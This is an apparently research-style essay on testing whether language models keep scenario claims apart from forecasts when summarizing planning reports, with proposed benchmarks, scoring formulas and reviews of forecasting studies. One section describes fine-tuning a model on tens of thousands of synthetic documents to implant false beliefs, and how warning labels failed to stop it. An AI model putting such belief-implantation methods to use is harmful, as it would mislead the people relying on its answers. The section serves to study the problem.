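| First | If a canal closes in 2031, as Scenario B assumes, traffic doubles by 2033 and ships queue for days. | **Claim:** traffic doubles by 2033 and ships queue for days. **Scenario:** B, canal closes in 2031. **Status:** assumed, not a forecast. |
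| Second | Traffic doubles by 2033 and ships queue for days (canal scenario). | **Claim:** traffic doubles by 2033, with queues. **Scenario:** B, canal closes in 2031. **Status:** not a forecast. |
| Third | Traffic doubles by 2033, with long queues. | **Claim:** traffic doubles by 2033. **Scenario:** B, canal closes. **Status:** not a forecast. |

In the second prose summary, the condition has moved into parentheses, where it is easy to cut. The third reads as a forecast. The version with fields no longer mentions the queues or the year of the closure, but a board member can still see that the doubling depends on a canal.

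Fields could also fail if a model wrongly wrote "Status: forecast" in the second round, because the error would look like a careful classification. A single scenario field may also be too small for a claim with two assumptions, such as the one about shipping lines leaving, which also depends on fuel prices. Kwon's fields had a similar weakness, since three of the six claims on which they did worst had two sources that disagreed. Giving each assumption its own line might help, but Kwon hasn't tested a format with room for more than one source.

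The authority's actual forecast also needs a record, such as "Claim: traffic grows by 2% a year to 2030. Scenario: none. Status: forecast." Without one, a model may treat the 2% figure as another hypothetical because every other record is marked "not a forecast". A simple program can check that each record has all three fields and that any scenario it names exists in the report, but checking whether the status is right still requires going back to the page the claim came from.

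## Whether a scenario changes the forecasts a model gives

A model can label every claim it reports from a scenario as hypothetical and still let the scenario affect its own forecasts. Suppose a board member asks an assistant how likely port traffic is to double by 2033, and it answers 18%. The assistant then reads a report's chapter on Scenario B and summarizes it correctly, including every assumption. When the board member repeats the question, the assistant answers 40%, a change that checking the summary against the report would not detect.

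The higher answer might be justified, because the chapter could contain evidence the assistant lacked, or the estimate might have risen only because the assistant had just read thirty pages about a doubling. No known study has tested this on a language model with a scenario document. Psychologists have run similar tests on people since the 1970s, and researchers have recently measured how models' probabilities respond to news, hearsay, irrelevant numbers and stories.

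### What imagining an event does to people

Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely than the other group did (Carroll, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978), even though the exercise had given them no new information about the voters.

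People become more confident that something will happen after imagining it or explaining why it might, according to experiments Derek Koehler reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler proposes that they have to treat the event as true for a while to do the task, and then keep interpreting the evidence from that point of view. Working out how the opposite could happen reduces the effect. Scenario planners ask people to do the same imagining and explaining, though usually for several futures.

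Added detail can also make people judge an event more likely. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, but people often judge that they are, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high. The invasion gave forecasters a reason to expect the break, just as the canal closure gives a reason to expect traffic to double.

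Scenario exercises can also widen the ranges people give for uncertain quantities, as Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Planners want this effect because most people's ranges are too narrow. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments, and found no general fall in confidence. Instead, the experts came to favor an investment more or less depending on how it fared in the scenario they had just considered. Tests of language models should therefore collect ranges as well as probabilities, since a wider range after reading several scenarios may be an improvement, but a higher probability for whichever scenario came last probably isn't.

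### Asking before and after

The simplest test uses two separate conversations. In the first, the tester asks the model for its own probability that traffic will double by 2033. In the second, the model reads Scenario B before getting the same question.

Comparing one forecast made with a scenario to one made without it proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a small forecasting model twice on 500 questions, and its two answers differed by an average of 6 percentage points. If a model varies that much at random, averaging 25 runs with the scenario and 25 without it would reduce the typical chance difference to 6/√25, or 1.2 points.

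Reading about a subject can also move a forecast when the text favors neither outcome. When Lu and Zhang gave three small forecasting systems five balanced articles on each question, the average forecast rose by 3 to 7 points. The tester therefore needs a control text of the same length as the Scenario B chapter, about the same port but with no bearing on future traffic, such as a history of the berths. The effect of Scenario B is the average estimate after reading it minus the average after reading the control.

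That difference still combines the effect of the chapter's evidence with the effect of its storytelling. To separate them, the tester can write Scenario B in two versions of equal length, with the same facts and arguments in both:

| What the model reads first | What its estimate shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting point |
| A history of the port's berths | The effect of reading about the port at all |
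| Scenario B as a plain analysis | The added effect of the evidence, and of learning that planners considered a closure |
| Scenario B as a story told from 2034 | The added effect of vividness, compared with the plain analysis |

It may be reasonable for a model to give a canal closure a slightly higher probability after reading the plain analysis, even if the text contains no evidence about canals. Planners have limited time, so the fact that they chose to study a closure suggests they don't think it absurd. The story conveys the same choice, so any further rise in the probability needs another explanation.

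The texts should leave out the authority's own probabilities, because a model may copy them. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models on short descriptions of people and projects, asking separately for the probability of success and of failure and checking whether the two added up to 100%. When a description included the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, all the models gave that figure. When it didn't, 14 of them rated success too high relative to failure, and the other two did the reverse. A tester can similarly ask how likely traffic is to double and, in another conversation, how likely it is not to.

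### Finding the belief that moved

Asking the model about the canal as well as the traffic helps explain why its traffic forecast shifts. Suppose that before reading the chapter, the model gives the canal a 0.2 chance of closing. It gives traffic a 0.5 chance of doubling if the canal closes and a 0.1 chance if it stays open, so the overall chance is 0.18. The chapter then argues convincingly that rival ports have no room for more ships, and the model raises the 0.5 to 0.7. Its overall estimate should rise to 0.22. To reach 0.40, the model would also have to raise the chance of a closure to about 0.5, and a chapter that merely assumes a closure gives it no reason to do that.

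If the model still says 0.2 for a closure but now says 0.40 for a doubling, its answers contradict each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten tests for such contradictions. Two of them suit the port example. Let F be the probability a model gives, C a closure and D a doubling. The first test requires that

F(C and D) = F(C) × F(D | C).

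The second requires F(D) to match the weighted average of the model's chances of a doubling with and without a closure, weighted the same way as in the planners' 22%.

The researchers asked each question separately and counted a failure if the answers contradicted each other at least as badly as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the first test on 41% of the question sets from prediction websites and 66% of those based on news articles. It failed the second on 47% and 45%, respectively.

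Models that did better on the first test also tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation between the size of their contradictions and their forecasting error was 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For the second test, which is closer to the port example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and stronger models may be better at both avoiding contradictions and forecasting.

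Consistent answers can still be poor forecasts. A model that gives 50% for every question passes several of the tests, including the second one above. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove particular contradictions, accuracy didn't reliably improve. A model could also raise its estimate of the chance of a closure to 0.5 after reading Scenario B and give 0.40 for a doubling. Those answers are consistent with each other, so the tester would notice the change only by comparing them with the model's earlier answers.

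### How far models move on news and hearsay

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) asked models for forecasts before and after showing them a news item, and used human forecasters as a reference. The models often changed their forecasts in the right direction, but by too little. A model that underreacts to news could still overreact to a vivid story, so this result doesn't show that scenarios have little effect on forecasts.

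The closest evidence on labels comes from Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, which measured how single sentences change a model's probabilities. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. The study used up to 240 everyday situations, each with a possible conclusion, one sentence that supports it and one that counts against it. If q₊ is the probability after the supporting sentence, q₋ the probability after the opposing one and p the original estimate, the average movement is

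s = [(q₊ − p) + (p − q₋)] / 2 = (q₊ − q₋) / 2.

The original estimate cancels out, so random variation in it doesn't affect s. A tester could use Scenarios A and B the same way, since trade slows in one and traffic doubles in the other.

When Jhang introduced sentences with "Here is something else you learned", probabilities moved by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average across 15 setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Introducing the same sentences with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 setups and made no clear difference in the other two. Hearsay therefore usually affected the forecasts less than established information did, but its effect was still considerable. That can be sensible, since people usually say things because they believe them, and the study doesn't establish how far the probabilities should move.

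A scenario should usually change a forecast less than hearsay does, because the scenario's author doesn't assert that the events will happen. A third version that begins "In one scenario" would show whether models make this distinction. If the probability moved as much as it did after "Someone said that", the model would be giving the planners' assumption the same weight as a rumor.

Cho and Koshiyama found that one favorable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. One of the favorable sentences said that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, which is a good reason to expect more success. Without a comparison sentence that is equally favorable in tone but uninformative, it is unclear how much of the change was due to framing.

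Reading long texts can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to support or oppose political statements before and after reading works by political and historical figures. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. The change generally grew as the models read 5,000, 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens of two conservative books, while any change from two progressive books usually came early.

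The thirty-page chapter on Scenario B would be about 19,000 tokens, well within the range Geng and colleagues tested. But the books they used argue for political positions, and their questions concern opinions rather than future events. A scenario written to challenge managers might shift a model's forecasts in a similar way, or labeling it as a scenario might weaken the effect.

### Numbers, stories and combined events

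An irrelevant number can influence an estimate, an effect called anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies this effect in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scenario documents are full of traffic figures, prices and dates, which could anchor a forecast even if the model ignores the story.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used an index to measure this. Suppose a tester writes two versions of Scenario B, one in which traffic reaches 150% of today's level and one in which it reaches 300%. After reading them, the model estimates actual traffic in 2033 at 120% and 132% of today's level. The index is

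ln(132/120) / ln(300/150) ≈ 0.14.

An index of 0 means that the figure had no effect, and 1 means that the estimate changed in full proportion to it.

When a random number generator supplied the irrelevant figures, the average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3 8B but small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the questions had factual answers, and a preliminary check showed that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of them. A model is less likely to rely on a supplied figure when it can already answer the question, so anchoring could be stronger for the port's traffic in 2033, which is not yet known.

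Asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single estimate lowered Qwen3's index to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20, so this remedy needs testing on each model.

Telling a model to ignore what it has read can also skew its predictions. In another of Jhang's experiments, models learned how an everyday situation had turned out, then were told to ignore that and predict the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't been told it. They may have overcorrected, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. For the port test, a fresh conversation is a better baseline than one in which the model is told to forget Scenario B.

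Recent models commit the conjunction fallacy less often than people do. Jhang cites a 2026 study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments rated a combined event as more likely than one of its parts, compared with 58.5% of people's. Cho and Koshiyama found rates of 0% to 10% in five other models. Those tests used short statements, so they don't show whether a long account of a canal closure would affect a model as the invasion of Poland affected the forecasters. A tester could ask for the probability that "a canal closes and traffic doubles" in one conversation and that "traffic doubles" in another, since asking both together would make it easier to notice that the first can't be more likely than the second. In Jhang's test, four of the setups rated combined events 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the less likely part, when they judged the statements separately.

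Researchers have also tried using stories to obtain forecasts. For *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (2024), Pham and Cunningham tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-2023. They asked the models, whose training data ended in September 2021, about events in 2022. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction. Others asked for a scene set after the event, such as a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, recites the past year's inflation figures. Pham and Cunningham ran each prompt 100 times.

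In GPT-4's stories, Will Smith won the Oscar for Best Actor every time and Jessica Chastain won Best Actress 42% of the time, but the stories didn't get Best Picture right. Direct prompts produced the correct acting winners much less often. ChatGPT refused to answer direct prompts about inflation and unemployment. The comparison doesn't show that storytelling improved the model's judgment, because it may only have avoided the refusals.

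The stories are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Naming the same winner in 100 stories out of 100 shows which story a model tends to write, and a model that would give an actor a 60% chance of winning might still choose that actor every time. Adding true information to the prompt didn't necessarily help either. When the prompt mentioned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Powell's inflation figures became lower and less accurate. A planner who asks a model for "a story about the port in 2034" and reads the traffic figure as a forecast would face the same problems.

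### When the scenario is in the training data

Developers may train a model on planning documents, deliberately or because the documents are on the public web. Unlike training, giving the model a document in a prompt leaves its parameters unchanged. The label "Scenario B" and the claim about traffic are in the context window together, and neither carries over to a new conversation.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make each token in a document more likely given the tokens before it. When the model trains on "Traffic doubles by 2033", some of that adjustment may affect its predictions only after "In Scenario B", and some may also affect its predictions in other text about the port. Training does not require the model to store the claim and its label together. If someone later asks about traffic without mentioning the scenario, the model's answer depends on how much of the adjustment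 applies outside the scenario.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how training on false claims affects a language model. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented it as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B (trained it further) on the mixture. The 24 claims ranged from plausible ones, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

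The researchers use "belief" mostly to describe how a model behaves. They checked whether a model fine-tuned on a claim used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F might use that temperature in code for a smart oven. Fine-tuning often produced belief in this sense, though not for some of the absurd claims.

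In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings in the training data would prevent this. They removed the warnings before questioning the models.

| Added to the training data | Later belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| A line at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Lower only for absurd claims |
| The same line, plus a note of which parts were false | Lower only for absurd claims |
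| A warning inside example chats | Lower only for absurd claims |
| An instruction to pretend the claim was true, above each document | None for absurd claims, and only partly reduced for others |
| The same instruction, in example chats | None for any kind of claim |

When asked directly, models easily recognized the labeled documents as false, so a comprehension test would not have shown that training on those documents would still change later answers. The researchers suggest that with an instruction to pretend, training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. That would explain the last row, but they didn't test the mechanism directly.

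The result was different when the researchers prompted a copy of the model, without further training, to pretend that a claim was true. It answered most questions as if the claim were true, but often abandoned the claim when told to scrutinize its answers. That is a failure if the goal is to implant a belief, but it is close to ideal for scenario planning, where the model should reason within Scenario B when asked to and drop the closure when asked what it expects to happen.

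A measurement of a model's internal activity suggests that claims the model learns through fine-tuning may keep some trace of being hypothetical. Researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads this activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. It could also have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

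The experiment differs from ordinary training on scenarios in two ways. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim, so a single port report would probably have little effect. A widely discussed scenario such as RCP8.5, which many texts also call "business as usual", is more likely to have one. The warnings also said that the documents were false, whereas a scenario label says only that the events are assumed. Planners try to make their scenarios plausible, and the warnings failed for plausible claims.

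Researchers could test scenario labels directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on documents that name Scenario B only in the heading, and another on documents that repeat "if the canal closes" beside each claim. They would train a third copy on unrelated reports about the port. They would then ask all three for the probability of a doubling, with no document in the prompt, and compare the first two copies' answers with the third's.

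## How to test a model on scenario-planning documents

Measuring how well a language model keeps scenarios separate from forecasts in long documents requires building a test. Researchers have already used many of the necessary parts on related problems. The table proposes additions that no known study has tried.

| Part of the test | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Invented names, and evidence at different distances | The same chapter labeled as a scenario in one copy and as a forecast in another |
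| Tasks | Summaries at several lengths, and repeated rewriting | Paired questions about the forecast and the scenario, and a one-step summary to compare with each chain |
| Scoring | Counting how many claims survive and how many of those change in certainty | Recording which scenario each claim belongs to |
| Sampling | Grouping related results instead of counting each one separately | Treating all copies of one report as a group |

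### Writing the documents

A tester could invent a port authority and write two versions of its report, each with three chapters on traffic up to 2033. The authority forecasts steady growth in one version and a canal closure in the other.

| Chapter | Growth-forecast copy | Canal-forecast copy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic grows by 2% a year | Forecast | Scenario B |
| Trade slows | Scenario A | Scenario A |
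| A canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033 | Scenario B | Forecast |

The two copies differ only in their headings and opening sentences. The canal chapter opens with "This scenario assumes that a canal closes in 2031" in the growth-forecast copy and "We expect a canal to close in 2031" in the canal-forecast copy, but "Traffic doubles by 2033" appears on the same page of both. A summary should report the doubling as part of a scenario for the first copy and as the authority's forecast for the second, so a model that always reports it as a forecast, or always adds "in one possible future", will fail on one of them. The budget and recommendations shouldn't mention traffic figures, because these could reveal which chapter is the forecast.

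The shared text has to read naturally under both labels, which limits its grammar. "Traffic would double" sounds odd in a forecast, and so does a past-tense story told from the viewpoint of 2034. Matched copies should therefore use the present tense or "will". The tester can still study past-tense stories by comparing them with a present-tense version of the same scenario.

As in tests of single sentences, some documents should use invented names and others real ones, because what a model learned in training can affect how it treats a hypothetical claim.

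The scenarios should also resemble ones that planners would write. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual criteria: each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the organization's decision and a challenge to its expectations, and the scenarios should differ from one another in structure. Differences between scenarios also help with scoring, because a summary that swaps the labels of Scenario A and Scenario B may contain no detectable error if traffic doubles in both. Abdelwahed and colleagues' planning software can rule out contradictory stories, such as one in which an oil embargo continues after the cartel enforcing it has split, but someone would still have to turn the sequences of events it produces into chapters.

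The tester should vary length, label distance and tense separately. A basic version might be 50 pages long and in the present tense, with five pages between the label and the claim. Other versions would each change one feature: the length to 20 or 200 pages, the label's position to the same paragraph as the claim or 25 pages away, or the tense to the past or the future with "will". This takes seven versions, whereas combining every option would take 27. To increase the distance without lengthening the report, the tester can move neutral material, such as descriptions of the berths, into the gap. These descriptions are factual statements inside a scenario chapter, so they also help show whether a model over-hedges.

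### What to ask the model to do

The main task is to summarize each report at several lengths, with limits tight enough to force the model to leave things out. In Kwon's first experiment on memory notes, the format of a qualification made no difference because the model compressed nothing. The notes averaged 60 characters and the stored versions averaged 90. In a later round, the strongest model kept every qualification in both formats. Kwon first concluded that there was no loss to prevent, then realized that the limits had been too loose to show one. Limits can also be too tight. With a limit of 12 words for eight notes, 43 of 60 claims gave the same result in both formats, mostly because the model had dropped the claims.

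For a 200-page report, a tester might ask for summaries of 20 pages, four pages and one page. A suggested rule of thumb is to keep the lengths at which models retain roughly a third to four-fifths of the scenario claims. The test should also include the length planners actually use, even if it produces few errors.

The question pairs ask separately about the forecast and the scenario:

| Question | Growth-forecast copy | Canal-forecast copy |
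|---|---|---|
| Does the report predict that traffic will double by 2033? | No | Yes |
| In Scenario B, does traffic double by 2033? | Yes | No |

A model should get credit only if it answers both questions about a copy correctly. Always answering "no" would get half of the individual questions right but neither pair. Random guessing would get a pair right 25% of the time. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation and in several plain wordings, because the models that Hasan and colleagues tested were sensitive to small changes in wording. An open question, such as "How much traffic does the authority expect in 2033?", is also useful because it doesn't reveal that the report contains scenarios.

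For the long continuation, the model reads the canal chapter and writes recommendations and an executive summary. Scoring each section separately would show whether the model drops the scenario label as the text gets longer.

The chain of summaries might go from 200 pages to 20, then to four, then to one, with the model given only the previous summary each time. In a separate run, the model summarizes the full report in one page directly. If the chain's last page contains more errors than the one-step summary, repeated rewriting is a likely cause. If both contain the same number of errors, shortening alone could explain them.

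Each task needs several runs, and half of them could include an instruction to keep every claim with its scenario, to measure how much the instruction helps. These tasks don't measure whether a scenario changes the model's own forecasts, which requires the separate before-and-after test.

### What to record for each claim

An answer key should record what happens, in which scenario, how strongly the report states it and who says so. These are examples from the growth-forecast copy:

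| Claim | Scenario | Strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic doubles by 2033 | B: a canal closes in 2031 | Will | Port authority |
| Some shipping lines leave | B, and fuel prices rise | Will | Port authority |
| Ships queue for days | B | Could | Harbour pilots |
| Traffic grows by 2% a year | None (forecast) | Expected | Port authority |
| The port has six deep-water berths | None (fact) | Certain | Port authority |

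Testers who write the documents themselves can complete the answer key before running any model. With a real report, people first have to find and label the claims, much as they do in modal dependency annotation. Du and colleagues avoided using language models for this step because the answer key would then have come from the same kind of model they were testing.

The scorer looks for each scenario claim in the summary and chooses one of four outcomes: missing, right scenario, reported as a forecast, or wrong scenario. Some cases need a rule in advance:

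- A heading counts as a label. If "Scenario B" stands above five bullet points, all five have the right scenario.
- A claim has the right scenario only if the summary includes all its assumptions. "If fuel prices rise, some shipping lines will leave" counts as a forecast, because the authority never said that fuel prices alone would drive them away.
- "Traffic could double by 2033" also counts as a forecast, because nothing connects it with the canal. The strength field shows that it says "could", so the tester can report such cases separately.

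### Calculating the scores

Let N be the number of scenario claims in the reports and K the number that appear in the summaries. Of those K claims, the summaries present F as forecasts and put W under the wrong scenario. Let P be the number of real forecasts that appear in the summaries, and H the number of those that the summaries present as hypothetical. Then

retention = K / N

scenario-to-forecast error = F / K

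wrong-scenario error = W / K

over-hedging = H / P.

Suppose that the reports contain 200 scenario claims and that 120 appear in the summaries, which is a retention of 60%. The results might be:

| Outcome | Claims | Share of the 120 retained | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right scenario | 78 | 65% | 39% |
| Reported as a forecast | 30 | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong scenario | 12 | 10% | 6% |
| Missing | 80 | – | 40% |

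If the summaries also contain 40 of the reports' forecasts and present four as hypothetical, over-hedging is 10%.

Both percentages for scenario-to-forecast errors are useful. Another model might keep only 40 of the 200 scenario claims and report 12 of them as forecasts. Its errors would be 6% of all scenario claims, compared with 15% for the first model, but 30% of the claims it keeps. It would produce fewer false forecasts because it keeps fewer scenario claims, but each claim it keeps is more likely to be reported as a forecast.

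Du and colleagues also calculate their error rates as shares of the claims retained. The wrong-scenario error is new, because they rate each finding's certainty on a scale but don't assign it to a scenario.

A test should give separate scores for whether a summary keeps the right scenario, the strength of each claim, and the claim's source. A summary that says "In Scenario B, ships will queue for days" has the right scenario, but it changes the document's "could" to "will" and may omit that this was the pilots' view.

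### How many documents a test needs

Because claims from the same chapter can fail together, counting them as separate evidence makes a result look more precise than it is.

If the 120 retained claims were independent, the 95% range around the 25% error rate would be about 17% to 33%. Suppose instead that they come from ten reports, with 12 claims each, and that errors within a report have a correlation of 0.5. The claims are then worth only about

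120 / [1 + (12 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 18

independent ones, and the range widens to about 5% to 45%. With the same correlation, 120 claims spread over 60 reports would be worth 80 independent ones. Writing more reports therefore helps more than adding claims to the same few.

The reports also need to cover different subjects, so twenty versions of one port report can't replace reports about twenty different organizations. On Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled fields had an advantage of only 3.7 percentage points for Kwon's first ten claims, which were all about office work, compared with 15.8 points for the full set of 60.

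Du and colleagues excluded notes with fewer than two levels of certainty and favored those with more. This gave them plenty of material to study, but because they selected notes for difficulty, their error rates don't estimate how often models go wrong on ordinary notes. Reports written for a scenario test have the same limitation.

### Choosing how to score the output

Each scoring method misses different errors, so a test should use more than one.

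| Instrument | Good use | Main weakness with scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-word count | Flagging sentences for a closer look | One heading can apply to many claims |
| Entailment model | Cheap checks of short passages | May accept a claim without its distant label |
| Judge model | Scoring thousands of claims | Needs explicit rules and human checks |
| Blind reader | Finding out what a summary conveys on its own | Can't tell whether the report supports it |
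| Human annotators | Checking the other instruments | Slow, and can overlook claims in dense text |

A cue-word counter searches for words such as "if", "would" and "scenario". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses some wordings. One of Kwon's counters recorded a loss when a model changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation". Du and colleagues could use a medical dictionary to match different names for the same illness, but no such dictionary would match "traffic doubles" with "twice as many ships arrive". Losing a single heading from a scenario summary hardly changes the number of cue words, even if that heading marked forty claims as hypothetical.

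An entailment model is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Metropolitansky and Larson compared one such model's judgments with their own labels for 80 claims. The judgments differed from the labels on 32 claims in one setup and 12 in another, while those of GPT-4o with a suitable prompt differed on five. A passage without its scenario heading can also mislead an entailment model. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, has a label for evidence that seems to support a claim only because conditions or other context are missing. The paper's own system doesn't solve this problem.

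Some scoring prompts are designed to ignore hedges, which help distinguish scenarios from forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to strip hedges before checking whether two answers contradict each other. This makes sense for comparing the content of answers, but a tester who reused the prompt would miss a change from "could" to "will".

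A judge model can follow rules written for scenarios, and it should receive the whole summary, one record from the answer key and the four possible outcomes. The judge prompt in *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts dropping "if", "unless", "assuming" or "might" as an error. In one of its examples, customers get a full refund if they cancel within a week, and the faulty version leaves out the condition. But the prompt accepts claims that omit nonessential details such as dates and locations. A judge might treat "In Scenario B" as one of those details, so a prompt for scenario documents should specify that scenario labels are essential.

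A blind reader, either a person or a model, sees only the summary and reports what the authority expects according to the summary, much like a board member who hasn't read the report. After fixing a fault that had discarded valid replies, Kwon rescored 1,941 stored notes with a single model as the reader, and 98% of the results stayed the same. But both sets of scores came from Claude models, so the check couldn't reveal a bias they shared. Ideally, neither the reader nor the judge should come from the same model family as the model under test.

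People should check a sample of the automatic scores, as they did for Belem and colleagues' judge. Practice improves agreement between the people checking. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators decided whether sentences contained factual claims and discussed their disagreements over two practice rounds. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.72 on the final data. People may find it easier to agree on which scenario a claim belongs to than on its degree of certainty, because the first question usually has a definite answer, but nobody seems to have measured this on long planning reports.

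A high agreement rate can also be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators check 100 claims and each marks ten as wrong, but only five of those are the same claims. They agree on 90% of the claims, since they also both accept 85. With these totals they would agree on 82% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Human labeling mistakes can also favor one version of a test. Kwon's hand labels differed from the blind reader's in seven cases, and in five of them Kwon had marked a claim as absent although its content was there. Six of the seven involved notes written with parentheses, which often ended up in crowded lists. Annotators of scenario summaries could similarly miss more claims in the shortest summaries. Having two people label the summaries separately would catch some of these mistakes.

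### How splitting a text can remove its conditions

A checking system that splits a text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, can remove the condition attached to a claim. The tester may then blame the model for an error it didn't make.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that flags a claim if it contains an adverbial clause, then splits it there. One example is "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." Splitting this sentence does little harm, because the writer is claiming that both events happened. If-clauses are adverbial clauses too, but someone who writes "If the canal closes in 2031, traffic doubles by 2033" is not claiming that either event will happen. Splitting this sentence the same way leaves "traffic doubles by 2033" as a separate claim. The split could still score perfectly on two of the paper's quality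 measures, because each piece contains only one clause and both dates survive.

Splitting an accurate summary into separate claims can make the model appear to have predicted the doubling. Splitting the source can put the claim into the answer key without its condition, so that a summary that has lost the condition appears correct. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy, gives different results depending on the splitting method. FActScore attributes unsupported claims to the model that wrote the text, even when the splitting caused the error.

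Liu and colleagues used two judge models to measure how often extracted claims followed from their source. For simple biographies, the rate was above 99% for all three extraction methods. For a more varied set of long answers, it was 91% to 93% when claims were reduced to a subject, a relation and an object, and 96% to 97% when they were written as sentences. Their own format, which attaches details such as times and conditions to a short claim, reached 98% to 99%. The failures included invented details and overgeneralizations, so the figures don't show how many failures were due to lost conditions.

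That format keeps the condition, but its scoring may be too generous for scenarios. Suppose a summary says that traffic doubles by 2033 in Scenario A, when the doubling belongs to Scenario B. The format would score the doubling, the date and the scenario separately. Two of the three are correct, so the claim would score 67% even though it misstates Scenario A.

An extractor may also discard scenarios before scoring begins. *DecMetrics* excludes hypothetical scenarios. Liu and colleagues' prompt excludes both hypothetical scenarios and predictions, so it could remove the port's real forecast too. *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, fictional stories and opinions. Its model receives at most three sentences before the one it is processing, which would usually leave out the chapter heading. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, 99% of the claims *VERISCORE*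 extracted followed from the source, but they covered only 56% of the verifiable information, so a high accuracy score can hide many omissions.

Splitting doesn't always do much damage. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, found splitting errors in 11 of 120 passages checked by hand. Most were minor, and none involved omitted information. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. Planning reports probably contain more conditions than veterinary answers, so splitting could do more damage there. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

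The benefits of splitting claims are uncertain too. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that fact-checking improved in some studies and got worse in others. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence supplied. With the largest Qwen model, checking each claim whole worked slightly better than their own method (an F1 of 86.2 against 85.9 out of 100), and with a smaller one it worked clearly better (87.6 against 83.5).

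For scenario documents, it is safer to search the whole summary for each claim in the answer key than to split the summary into claims. A tester who has to split it can check, as in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), whether each claim includes any time, attribution, condition or scope it needs. The tester should also measure the splitter's error rate on sentences that contain conditions. If the splitter drops 5% of the conditions, about four of the 78 correct claims in the worked example will look like forecasts, and the model's measured error will rise from 25% to 28%.

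### Checking one report by hand

A planning team can run a small version of this test without special software. It can pick 20 scenario claims and 10 forecasts from a report it knows well, favoring claims that contain a number and appear far from their headings. One person fills in the four fields for each claim before anyone runs the model. The model then writes the kind of summary the team normally uses.

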